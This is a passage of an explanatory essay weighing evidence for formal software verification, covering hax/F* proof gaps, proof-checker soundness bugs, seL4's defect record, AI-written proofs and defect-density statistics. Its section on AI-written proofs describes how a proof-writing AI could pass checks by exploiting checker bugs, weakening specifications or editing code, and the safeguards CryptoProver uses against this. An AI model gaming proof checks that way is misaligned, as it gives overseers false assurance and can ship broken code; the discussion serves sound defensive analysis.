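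Another program implements the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library specifies only that a rotation takes a number and returns a number, so F* would also accept a program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6. Official test data, which specify the exact output, would expose that mistake.

Two programs contain loops that retry until a random candidate is acceptable. ML-DSA needs such a loop for signing, because a signature with unsuitable numbers reveals information about the secret key. To reason about the loop, F* needs a quantity that decreases with each iteration. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax inserts the constant 0. F* would then have to prove that 0 is less than 0, which is impossible, so it can't prove anything about what the loop does.

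F* fully accepted three of the five programs: the two about Ed25519 and ChaCha20, and one in which numbers could silently overflow if another part of the program broke a stated condition. Both programs with loops failed the full check, which Symbolic Software attributes to an unrelated limitation of F*. These failures create false confidence only when developers respond by admitting the module, which tells F* to accept it without proof. Symbolic Software says projects using hax commonly do this with such loops.

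None of the five programs is part of libcrux, so the paper demonstrates possible failures rather than actual ones. The Ed25519 example depends on a programmer writing a false assumption, which a reviewer can find by searching for the word `assume`. Symbolic Software itself confirmed that hax works as advertised on simple loops and explicit arithmetic, where F* rejected code that violated its specification.

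Symbolic Software notified hax's maintainers before publication and said the loop problem could be fixed with a one-line change. Cryspen does not appear to have published a direct reply. Its later release, hax 0.4, can send programs to the prover Lean through Aeneas, a translator that starts from a later stage of the Rust compiler. Kobeissi had named Aeneas as an example of the approach needed to close two of hax's deeper gaps. The new route may close them, but not for proofs that still use F*.

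### When a checker accepts a falsehood

A soundness bug in the proof checker could undermine even a faithful translation. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the prover behind CompCert. Several involved the rule that stops circular proofs. In Coq, a proof by induction is a function that calls itself, and each call must use a smaller input. Without this rule, someone could "prove" any statement with a function that just calls itself with the same input. Other bugs were in the code that speeds up calculations inside proofs. One let users prove a falsehood by defining a type with more than 255 cases.

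Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that such a bug has corrupted CompCert by accident. A developer would have to trigger the bug while trying to prove something false about an optimisation, the faulty proof would have to look normal to anyone reading the source code, and the optimisation would have to fail so rarely that testing missed it. CompCert also makes little direct use of the fast-calculation machinery, and a separate checking program confirms that its developers have not switched off the rule against circular proofs.

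Coq's kernel rechecks every step of a proof, regardless of how the developer found it. F* and Dafny instead turn each claim into formulas and rely on an automatic solver, usually Z3, to decide whether a counterexample exists. If the solver wrongly reports that none exists, the tool accepts a false claim. The solver is a large program, and testers have developed ways to find such mistakes in it.

One of these, semantic fusion, starts with two formulas known to have solutions, such as "x > 0 and x > 1" and "y < 0 and y < 1". The tester joins them, adds a variable z = x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y and some of y with z − x. The resulting formula looks different but must still have a solution, such as x = 2, y = −1, z = 1. A solver that reports no solution has a soundness bug. Donaldson, who describes this method, has also fuzzed verification tools.

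Donaldson's group applied a similar idea to commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware companies use to confirm that a circuit design matches a higher-level description before they approve it. The group's tool, Equifuzz, generates complicated designs that are equivalent to trivial ones. Suppose a design always outputs 7, but the checker wrongly reports a case where it outputs 3. This error is a nuisance but not a danger, because the checker has only failed to prove something true. The tester then runs the checker on the claim that the design outputs 3, to see whether it will also report a false claim as proven.

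Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds in major commercial products, and the manufacturers fixed them. Several teams, including Donaldson's, have also fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. Donaldson does not give totals for Equifuzz or the Dafny work, so these results show that testers can find soundness bugs in professional tools, but not how common such bugs are.

Even so, the record for human-written proofs supports Donaldson, who doubts that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice. Monniaux and Boulmé report no CompCert error caused by a Coq soundness bug, and the tool faults in IronFleet, including one that made the build tool hide prover crashes, caused no wrong results. Known harm has come far more often from unproven code and, in HACL*, from mistaken specifications.

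### Proofs written by AI

The argument that nobody will exploit a soundness bug by accident depends on the author wanting a true theorem and understanding roughly why it holds. An AI agent that writes proofs may make thousands of attempts and keep whichever one the checker accepts. If a bug in the checker makes a false claim provable, such a search could find the invalid proof even if nobody intended to deceive. Monniaux and Boulmé explicitly relied on the assumption that CompCert's designers would not write code to trigger Coq's bugs. That assumption is weaker for an automated search, particularly one trained to get proofs accepted.

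Donaldson is enthusiastic about AI-written proofs because an independent program checks them, so users don't have to trust the AI. If the checker is sound, this is a good reason to accept a proof of a statement that people have examined. It gives no protection if the AI can change the statement, which is usually much easier than finding a bug in the checker's kernel.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that uses AI to write proofs for existing libraries without changing their executable code. For example, it verified a widely used Rust implementation of ChaCha20 against a specification of the published standard. Before accepting a proof, the system runs eight checks. They reject proofs that weaken a specification, invent an axiom, break another module or cause the verifier to accept code without a proof. They also screen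 for edits to protected files, changes to the tools, and proofs copied from the project's history. The AI works in an isolated environment that does not contain the reference proof.

Most of these checks address shortcuts that would also have been available in libcrux, where admitted modules, false axioms and unrun proofs all let a project appear verified. A script can detect many of these shortcuts by comparing files and listing axioms. A soundness bug in the checker is harder to detect, because the checker reports success. The best defence is probably a second, independently written checker.

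CryptoProver can verify a library within hours once it has trusted definitions and the contracts, which state what each function must do. An error in the definitions or contracts would pass all eight checks if the proof was consistent with it. If an AI also writes the specification, people need to examine it as carefully as they once examined code.

In the libcrux decompression error, the specification required 0 to decompress to 104, while the Rust code correctly returned 0. The missing proof would therefore have failed if someone had run it. A person might then have checked the standard and corrected the specification. An agent allowed to edit the code and told only to make the proof pass could instead have changed the Rust code to return 104. The proof would then have been valid, but libcrux's ML-KEM would have stopped working correctly with other software.

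## One kernel in proven and unproven versions

CompCert and GCC have different developers and features, and GCC optimises more aggressively, so proof may explain only part of the gap between their bug counts. The operating-system kernel seL4 allows a closer comparison because a single project maintains one design for many kinds of processor and has proofs for only some of the versions.

A kernel divides memory and processor time among programs and stops them from interfering with each other. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves device drivers, file systems and most other services to ordinary programs. Heiser (2026) gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. A program can use memory, or anything else seL4 manages, only if it holds a capability, which is a token it cannot forge.

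### Which versions have proofs

A configuration of seL4 is a build for one kind of processor with a particular set of options, such as support for several cores or virtual machines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists the theorems that a configuration may have. Functional correctness means that the C code behaves only as the specification describes. Binary correctness extends this to the machine code. The security theorems show that one program can't change another's data (integrity), learn its secrets (confidentiality) or interfere with its resources (availability) without permission.

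The seL4 team finished the first functional-correctness proof in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports proofs that reach the compiled code on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, and functional correctness on 64-bit x86. In June 2026, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the functional-correctness proof on RISC-V of MCS, a new scheduler for systems such as cars, where critical and less critical software share a processor. It completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm that August (Proofcraft, 2026). Versions of the kernel that run on several cores at once still have no finished proof, and neither does support for virtual machines on x86.

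The label "verified" can therefore cover different properties. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* marks a feature "FC" if it has only functional correctness, "FCI" if it also has integrity, and "Yes" if it has confidentiality too.

Even a verified configuration contains unproven code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. It left out the boot code and 600 lines of assembly. An older list of seL4 caveats also excludes the code that manages caches, which hold copies of memory inside the processor, and the TLB, a table the processor uses to translate addresses. The proofs assume that these parts work. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warned seL4's users that "verified" does not imply zero bugs and that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified.

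### Zero defects, and seven

The seL4 Foundation reports "no functional correctness defects in verified code" since 2009, and no integrity defects in that code since the integrity proofs. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified configurations, including mature ones for multicore processors and x86 virtual machines. They also found small defects in every class of unproven code inside verified configurations.

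The seL4 Foundation gives no totals for these, but its release notes describe security-relevant bugs one by one. *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) lists three, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) lists one, and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three more. *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026) has no section on security-relevant bugs.

| Fixed in | Defect | Severity | Affected configurations |
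|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | Crash when delivering an interrupt to an unattached virtual processor | Critical | Unverified (Arm, multicore with virtual machines) |
| 13.0.0 | Crash when discarding cached data for a page not mapped as writable | Critical | Unverified (64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode) |
| 13.0.0 | Cleared memory not fully flushed from the cache | Medium | Some Arm platforms, verification status not given |
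| 14.0.0 | Crash from faulty records of virtual processors | Critical | Unverified (x86 virtual machines) |
| 16.0.0 | Crash during a cache operation on unmapped memory | Critical | 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, including verified |
| 16.0.0 | Virtual-machine software can run its own code inside the kernel | Critical | Unverified (64-bit x86 virtual machines) |
| 16.0.0 | One register's contents leak between programs | Medium | Arm in hypervisor mode, including verified |

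Five of the seven are critical. Four affected only unverified configurations, and two also affected verified ones.

Unproven code had many more defects than these seven, because the notes list many other fixes as ordinary changes. One such fix, in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release*, concerned the lock that should let only one processor core at a time into a protected part of the kernel. A core joins the queue for the lock and marks its place as "pending". On Arm and RISC-V, other cores could see the new place in the queue before they saw the mark. The next core in line then read an old "granted" mark and entered while another core was still inside.

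### How a verified configuration can crash

The critical bug on 32-bit Arm affected every earlier version of seL4. A program with enough capabilities could map a block of memory and then map and unmap a page table, the structure that records which addresses the program can use. This could leave the program with a stale capability for memory that was no longer mapped. If the program then requested a cache operation on that memory, the kernel attempted it without checking whether the mapping still existed. The processor raised a fault inside the kernel, and the whole system stopped.

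The functional-correctness theorem assumes that cache operations work, so the bug doesn't contradict it. Microkit and CAmkES, two common frameworks for building systems on seL4, don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger the bug, so fewer systems are at risk.

The register leak is similar. When the kernel switches from one program to another, it must save and restore the processor's registers. It failed to do this properly for the PAR_EL1 register, so one program could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The release notes describe a "limited compromise of integrity" in verified Arm configurations. The integrity proof for 64-bit Arm was already complete, but it assumes that context switching works.

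The 2024 cache bug shows how much the count of zero functional-correctness defects in verified code depends on where the project draws the verification boundary. The kernel cleared a block of memory, but on some Arm processors the cleared version stayed in a cache and the old contents remained in main memory, where a program that bypassed the cache could still read them. According to the release notes, this "breaks functional correctness in the sense that" the memory may not yet look cleared. The Foundation doesn't count the bug as a functional-correctness defect in verified code, presumably because cache flushing is one of the proof's assumptions.

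The count of zero also excludes errors in the specification. A mismatch between the proven code and its specification would mean that the proof checker or the mathematical model of C was wrong. Nobody has reported such a mismatch, which is evidence that both are correct. The project did the counting itself, but the source code and proofs are public, so an outsider who found a counterexample could publish it.

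The Foundation runs hundreds of tests on every change to seL4. Some of them cover proven code, and the Foundation says these test the specification by checking that the kernel does what its developers intended.

### The 2026 audit

Later in 2026, the project released version 17.0.0. According to the seL4 Foundation's announcement in *seL4 News*, the work focused on fixing problems in unverified configurations and auditing unproven code in verified ones. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems. Some of the changes affect security, and it advises users to upgrade.

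The announcement does not give the number or severity of the problems. It reports no failure of a proved property and says the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about".

This supports the proofs less than it may seem to, because an audit of unproven code can't be expected to find bugs in proven code. A search of the proven code that found nothing would be a much better test, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement that it had done one. The audit is better evidence about the unproven code, which still had security problems after more than ten years of use.

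### Bugs found by proving

The clearest evidence that verification removed defects from seL4 comes from before the first proof was complete. Trustworthy Systems counted 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects that used the kernel had exposed 16 before the C verification began in earnest, and the team found the other 144 during the verification. A failed proof attempt can reveal a bug, much as with the LLVM optimisation described earlier.

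These numbers don't show that proof is nine times as good as testing at finding bugs. The testing was a by-product of early use, and Trustworthy Systems doesn't say how much effort went into it. It came first, so it probably found the easiest bugs. Further testing would have found some of the 144, and the published total doesn't separate serious bugs from trivial ones. Still, verification could only have left the kernel with more defects overall by adding more than the 144 it found, less any the team would have found anyway.

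Later proofs have continued to expose bugs. In version 14.0.0, the developers fixed one that affected virtual machines on Arm. If the program managing a virtual machine changed the machine's timer settings, the kernel would restore the old ones after a certain sequence of switches between programs. Two people found this bug independently, one while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm.

That configuration already had a functional-correctness proof, which had not exposed the fault. The specification may have allowed the kernel to lose the new settings, or the mistake may have been in register handling that the proof assumed was correct. Neither would change the project's count of zero. Proving a stronger property, or looking carefully a second time, can reveal problems that an earlier proof missed.

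The proofs of the MCS scheduler also exposed some of the bugs fixed in version 16.0.0. MCS had been available for years without a proof, so testing and use had missed these bugs.

### Is the comparison fair?

The unverified configurations differ from the verified ones in more than their lack of a proof. On a multicore processor, two cores can run kernel code at once, and programmers have to consider every way their steps might interleave. This makes the code harder both to write correctly and to verify, and Trustworthy Systems says it has to develop a new framework for proofs about concurrency. Some of the extra bugs in unverified configurations may therefore come from the same difficulty that delayed their proofs.

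New code's tendency to have more bugs explains only part of the record. Of the four bugs in the table that affected only unverified configurations, two were recent. The interrupt crash existed only in versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0, and the bug that let virtual-machine software run code inside the kernel first appeared in 13.0.0, which introduced 64-bit virtual machines on x86. The other two had existed since versions 4.0.0 and 5.0.0.

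Light use of a configuration could bias the comparison in either direction, because developers may leave more bugs in it but users will report fewer of them. The Foundation admits that it had not thoroughly tested the configuration with the interrupt crash.

Another bias probably makes the proofs look less useful than they are. Many seL4 configurations share much of their code, so when a proof exposes a bug in that code, the unverified configurations get the fix too. This may be one reason the unverified configurations have fewer defects than ordinary software of the same size, as the Foundation reports they do.

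Two of the crashes happened when a program requested a cache operation on memory that was not mapped in the way the kernel expected. One affected an unverified 64-bit Arm configuration, and the other affected verified 32-bit Arm configurations. The proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct, so the verified configurations had no more protection from this kind of defect than the unverified one. A difference between verified and unverified configurations should appear only in code that the proofs cover, and that is where the project reports it.

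A better comparison would follow the same code before and after its proof. This will soon be possible with MCS on RISC-V, which had a list of known bugs before June 2026 and now has a functional-correctness proof. If the proven code stays free of such bugs through several years of use, it will be hard to attribute the change to a simpler design.

### What else twenty person-years could buy

According to Trustworthy Systems, the design, documentation, implementation and verification of seL4 took about 25 person-years. Most of that time went into the proof, which was 200,000 lines long. The total includes research and new tools, and the team thought it could repeat the work in less than ten person-years.

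Lim and colleagues estimate that the proof took about twenty person-years, which is roughly 4,400 working days. Testers with that much time could have spent half a day on every line of C in the kernel. The 144 bugs amount to about one for every 30 days of proof work. Testing can find bugs faster than that, at least in larger programs. Csmith's developers reported more than 325 compiler bugs in three years. Even if ten people had worked on it full time, that would be about one bug for every 20 days of work.

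The comparison makes testing look more effective than it would be on seL4, because GCC and LLVM are much larger and have more bugs to find. Testers would gradually run out of easy bugs in a small kernel. But they could also have spent part of the twenty years testing the unproven boot code, cache operations and multicore builds on real hardware. Several of the later critical bugs were in those areas. For example, testing cache operations on stale capabilities might have caught the crash on 32-bit Arm years earlier.

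Testing could not have established that a program on seL4 can never read another program's secrets without permission. Whether that guarantee is worth twenty person-years of work depends on how many systems use the kernel and what they would lose if isolation failed. The effort is easier to justify for a small kernel that many critical systems rely on than for a program that changes every week.

Buyers who need strong assurance may also have to pay for certification. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest class of evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million, which is more than the 25 person-year project would cost if a person-year cost under $348,000. Trustworthy Systems argues that certification would also provide less assurance than verification,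 although it has an obvious interest in the comparison.

A proof also takes a lot of work to maintain and extend. The proof files had grown to about 500,000 lines by 2015 and are now close to a million, while the kernel has grown only slightly. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large verification projects, which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Donaldson moved from formal methods to fuzzing partly because fuzzers can test programs with millions of lines.

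One speaker in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) argues that better security at scale depends "far less on stronger proofs" than on getting more people to use systems like seL4. The speaker builds such systems for governments and companies, and complains that work in the field tends to stay in the laboratory.

### When AI writes the proof

AI has changed how much work proofs take since the team built seL4. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, that would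 take 18,000 person-years.

That figure exaggerates the saving, because an AI may write a long proof where a person would look for a short one. The theorems are also weaker than seL4's. The system turned each library's existing fuzzing tests into a specification, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program fail. This establishes much less than functional correctness, which would require specifying everything the library should do. The compression library described earlier, lean-zip, has a stronger kind of AI-written proof, but its main theorem is a single equation.

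As with seL4, attempting proofs exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

AI has also made it easier to look for bugs without a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which make a program break its own rules without necessarily crashing it. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in four open-source projects. In this research, "proof" means an informal argument that the code is correct, which no proof checker examines.

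| Method | Found when told which rule the bug broke | Found without being told |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | Not reported |
| Fuzzing with model-written checks | 1 | Not reported |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible inputs at once. The sample is small, and some of these bugs may have been in the models' training data, but the difference between the columns is large. When the model was given the rule to prove, the proof attempt exposed every bug. Without the rule, it missed 13, slightly more than a plain code review missed.

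This fits the view in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs now take less work. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with both. The seL4 team had a detailed kernel specification to prove things about, which most software lacks.

As proofs take less work to write, they could soon cover more of seL4's ordinary C code, such as the boot code. The bugs that reached verified configurations are harder to eliminate this way. Proving that a cache operation is safe requires an accurate mathematical model of how the processor handles caches and address translation. Trustworthy Systems calls the problem of bringing the TLB into such proofs "hitherto-unsolved". Writing proofs faster would also not show whether a model matches the chip.

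## What defect counts and densities can show

The number of known bugs in a program depends on how many it has and how hard people have looked for them. Anyone who treats a low count as evidence for verification first has to estimate how many bugs the search would have found if they had been there.

### How often a search finds nothing

Suppose a component has 8,000 lines of code and similar components average one defect per thousand lines. It should then have about 8 defects. The actual number varies, and if defects occur independently it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If a search finds each defect with probability d, it finds 8d defects on average, and the chance that it finds none is

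e^(−8d).

Suppose the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8, and a search finds each defect independently. If the search has a 10% chance of finding each defect, it will find none about 45% of the time, because e^(−0.8) is about 0.45. If the chance is 80%, it will find none about 0.2% of the time.

Now suppose a proof would cut the expected number of defects from 8 to 0.8:

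| Share of defects the search finds | Chance of a clean result with 8 expected | Chance of a clean result with 0.8 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 53% |

The weak search is about twice as likely to find no defects if the proof worked as if it did nothing. The strong search is about 300 times as likely. Finding no defects is therefore strong evidence that the proof worked only if the search was strong.

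### Judging a fuzzer by its other results

Nobody knows the value of d for a real search, but a tool's record on other programs gives some indication of it. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in every other compiler that Yang and colleagues tested, so its failure to find any in the later version of CompCert is stronger evidence than a clean result from an untried tool.

The number of bugs a tool finds doesn't show its detection rate, the share of existing bugs that it finds. Csmith found 202 bugs in LLVM, only about 2% of all LLVM bug reports. That percentage can't serve as its detection rate, because the reports include bugs in parts of LLVM that Csmith doesn't test and omit bugs that nobody has noticed. A tester can measure the detection rate more directly by putting known bugs back into a program, such as ones its developers have already fixed. If the tool finds 40 out of 50, its detection rate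 for bugs of that kind is about 80%.

The rate also depends on how the tester sets up the tool. Yang and colleagues ran Csmith for 24 hours at each of several program sizes, and test programs of about 81 kilobytes exposed the most distinct crashes. Someone who ran it only on short programs would have underestimated how many bugs a compiler had.

A fuzzer's success on one program is a poor predictor of its success on another if the programs have different kinds of bugs. Csmith mainly tests a compiler's middle end, where CompCert has proofs, so it may rarely trigger the kinds of bugs left in CompCert. For instance, Csmith did not test functions that take a variable number of arguments. The stack-frame bug that CompCert's developers fixed in 2023 required such a function to trigger it, so the 2011 experiment could not have exposed a bug like it.

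Earlier testing also affects defect counts. Donaldson points out that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends as much on the program's reliability, including what previous fuzzing has removed, as on the fuzzer's quality. If a new fuzzer finds few bugs in GCC, it may be weak, or earlier fuzzers may have found the easy ones. A fair comparison requires programs with similar amounts of prior testing.

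### A hundred million runs without a memory error

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that never fail. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%, so 3/n is an upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence.

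*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports 105,823,818 fuzzing runs of the lean-zip library that found no memory error in its own code. By the rule of three, this gives a 95% upper limit of about one error in 35 million runs. Even taken at face value, that limit would allow almost three errors a day in a service that unpacks 100 million files daily.

Some systems need far lower failure rates. Butler and Johnson of NASA discuss a target of one failure in a billion hours for life-critical software. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to run the software for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. No feasible amount of testing could establish that rate, which is a strong argument for proof in such systems.

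The limit for lean-zip is also less reliable because the runs were not independent. The main fuzzer, AFL++, makes new inputs by altering earlier ones, and the whole campaign started from 359 files. Thousands of runs may have differed by only a byte or two and followed the same path through the code, in which case they added little evidence beyond the first. The runs were also split among six parts of the library, so each part was tested by only some of them. The agent built separate versions of the software with error detectors, but any runs on an ordinary version would have missed memory errors that caused no visible failure.

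The inputs also did not resemble real use. Most people unpack valid files, while a fuzzer produces mostly damaged ones, so it may find bugs that no ordinary user would encounter and miss one that appears only in a large, valid archive.

The failure rate on random files hardly matters to an attacker. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurred when the size stated in a ZIP file was within 24 bytes of 2⁶⁴. If the size were a random 64-bit number, the chance of an overflow would be less than one in 700 quadrillion, but an attacker can write such a size into the file.

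### Why densities are hard to compare

Dividing known defects by lines of code accounts for differences in size, but verified and unverified components usually differ in other ways too.

Teams tend to verify small, stable, important components and often assign their best people to the work, so these components might have had few bugs without a proof. Size alone complicates comparing them with unverified ones. *Balancing static and dynamic testing* (Hatton, 2000) shows that defect density follows a U-shaped curve in systems written in several languages and is highest in the smallest and largest components. Defects also cluster. In one IBM operating system, 4% of the modules contained 47% of the defects, so a team that picks a single module to verify may pick one that was unusually good or bad to begin with.

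Fault density can vary widely among programs that were never formally verified. Hatton used an automated tool to look for known types of fault in Fortran programs. In two programs that did the same kind of work, the tool found 140 faults per thousand lines, weighted by seriousness, in one and none in the other.

Preparing a program for proof changes it too. SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language for critical software, leaves out pointers, recursion and `goto` statements, partly to make proofs manageable. This rules out some bugs before anyone attempts a proof, just as Lean's type system prevents most memory errors in lean-zip. A comparison of defect counts between a SPARK program and an ordinary C program would therefore reflect the effects of the language and the simpler design as well as the proof.

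Even the number of lines is open to interpretation. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, describe SHOLIS, a SPARK program that helps naval crews judge whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. Its 133,000 lines consist of:

| Type of line | Number |
|---|---|
| Ada statements | 14,000 |
| Ada declarations | 13,000 |
| Annotations about the flow of data | 54,000 |
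| Annotations for proofs | 20,000 |
| Blank lines and comments | 32,000 |

If users found ten defects in SHOLIS, the density would be 0.08 per thousand lines of all kinds, 0.37 per thousand lines of statements and declarations, or 0.71 per thousand statements. The highest figure is about nine times the lowest. Verified programs often contain many annotations, so counting every line makes their defect densities misleadingly low.

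The known defect density of code also changes with use. Finney (1998), a thesis on the evidence for formal methods, criticises a well-known claim about CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. IBM's developers had specified 37,000 lines of a new release in Z, a mathematical notation. In the first eight months, customers reported about 2.5 times fewer problems in this code than in the rest. But the rest apparently included a lot of old, heavily used code, where people had had more chance to find bugs. Many customers had not yet switched to the new release, and few had used its new features. Finney also notes that the chart of IBM's results had no scale on its vertical axis.

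### A high density in a small shim

A small, unproven layer can have a very high density of bugs even when the whole system has few. Suppose a shim has 400 lines and 8 defects, as many as Fonseca and colleagues found in Verdi's, and connects a 10,000-line core to the network. If the core would have had one defect per thousand lines without a proof, and a proof removes them all, the figures are:

| | Defects before proof | Density before | Defects after proof | Density after |
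|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (10,000 lines) | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim (400 lines) | 8 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Whole system | 18 | 1.7 | 8 | 0.8 |

The shim's density of 20 defects per thousand lines is the same as before the proof, and the system now has fewer than half as many defects. The density is also unstable because the shim has only 400 lines, so one more bug would raise it by 2.5 per thousand. It is still useful for deciding where to test next. A reviewer can read the whole shim in an afternoon and may find most of the remaining bugs.

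### An air-traffic system built partly with formal methods

Field data on these questions are scarce. The US National Academies reported in 2007 that complete and reliable data on how well particular development methods work are "hard to come by". Much of the available data covers formal methods in general, which include mathematical specifications without any proofs.

One of the most detailed studies concerns CDIS, which shows flight and weather information to air-traffic controllers in London. The company Praxis delivered it in 1992, with nearly 200,000 lines of C. Its developers designed some modules in formal notations and others informally. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, used the project's fault records to compare the two groups. Finney reproduces their figures:

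| Measure | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of delivered code | about 102,000 | about 78,000 |
| Code changes due to faults before delivery, per thousand lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Code changes after delivery, per thousand lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

Before delivery, the formally designed modules and the others had almost the same rate of changes. The two groups may have started with equally many faults, or one may have had fewer but the developers found a larger share of them. The changes after delivery suggest that the formally designed modules had fewer faults left. By June 1994, there had been 59 changes to those modules and 126 to the others, a difference too large to attribute to chance if the changes were independent.

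Unlike most comparisons, the study held the company, product and programming language constant. However, it did not separate the effect of the design method from the effects of the developers and the type of module. Praxis used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those to its best developers. The informal group included the user interface, where people notice faults easily. The unit-test figures are also based on 692 informal modules, while the earlier analysis lists 469. Using the lower number would give 1.04 faults per informal module.

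Pfleeger and Hatton found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. But the code had an unusually simple structure, even in the informally designed modules, and they thought the formal specification of the whole system was a likely reason. If they were right, comparing formally and informally designed modules understates the benefit of formal methods, because both kinds gained from the specification. In the lecture slides *Empirical Software Engineering*, Tian (2014) calls the overall result inconclusive, with some indications in favour of formal methods.

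CDIS is weak evidence about verification in particular because its developers did few proofs. When they tried some proofs for the network software, they found a concurrency fault that they believed testing would have missed.

Industrial averages are even harder to interpret. Hall, in *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods*, gives a density of 0.04 defects per thousand lines for software delivered by Praxis. The averages for other companies range from 7.5 to 1.05, depending on their rating on a five-level scale of how well they organise development. Hall led the formal work on CDIS at Praxis, and the comparison does not control for the type of software, the amount of use or the way each company counted defects. CDIS had about 1.0 changes per thousand lines after delivery, so the 0.04 figure must come from other projects or a different way of counting.

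### Faults that proof found in SHOLIS

King and colleagues measured how efficiently proof and testing found faults in SHOLIS. Engineers first wrote about 150 proofs on paper for its Z specification. Later they used SPARK's tools to try to prove about 9,000 statements about the code, such as that a particular division never divides by zero. The tools proved 6,800 automatically.

Work on the Z proofs for SHOLIS exposed 50 faults in the specification. Some were operations that contradicted a rule the system had to maintain, and others were missing cases. Over the same period and with similar effort, an independent team writing test cases from the specification found four faults. This bears on whether verification moves mistakes into specifications, because the proof work removed mistakes from this one. System tests later found others, including cases where the Z did not capture what users needed.

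The proofs about the code found fewer faults, mostly rare conditions that could make the program stop. One more serious fault let an engineer put the test system into a clearly invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Unit tests found errors in two critical calculations that SPARK's proof system could not analyse because it had no precise model of rounding.

King and colleagues calculated that proof about the code found more faults per day of work than unit testing did, even though much of the unit testing came first and had probably removed the easiest faults. Their figures cover only one system and don't show how serious the faults were or how many remained after delivery. Some of the 50 faults came to light without a failed proof, because proving a specification also requires reading it closely.

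### Two teams and a badge reader

*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) reports a much more controlled experiment. A US government customer paid two companies to write the same program, which checks a person's card and PIN and opens a gate. The companies received equal funding and the same specification, in which the customer had hidden two faults. One company used a well-organised conventional process. The other wrote a formal model and generated C++ code from it with a tool called Specware.

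The University of Maryland then ran 7,000 tests on each program, 200 for each of 35 ways of using the gate, and looked for critical failures, such as admitting someone without a valid card. The target was for 99% of transactions to have no such failure.

| | Conventional process | Formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 296 | 398 |
| Test cases run by the developers | 16 | 30 |
| Transactions without a critical failure | 56% | 77% |

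Both programs missed the target by a wide margin, although both companies had declared their work correct. The formal team had found the two hidden faults, and the other team had not. But the experiment did not test verification, because the formal team spent the time it had set aside for proofs on a bug in Specware's code generator. A count of defects in the finished program would not include this lost time.

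The result also shows that defect density is a poor measure of how often a program fails. Widmaier and colleagues attribute most of the formal program's failures to two simple timing errors, without which 98% of transactions would have succeeded. Two errors in 398 lines is a density of 5 per thousand lines, but they made more than a fifth of all transactions fail. In *Experiments Suggest High-Level Formal Models and Automated Code Synthesis Significantly Increase Dependability* (2001), Green and Westfold trace the problem to a single misread timing requirement. They worked for the Kestrel Institute, which developed Specware.

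The 7,000 tests measured the reliability of each program precisely, but only one team used each method, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. Separating them would have required more teams rather than more tests.

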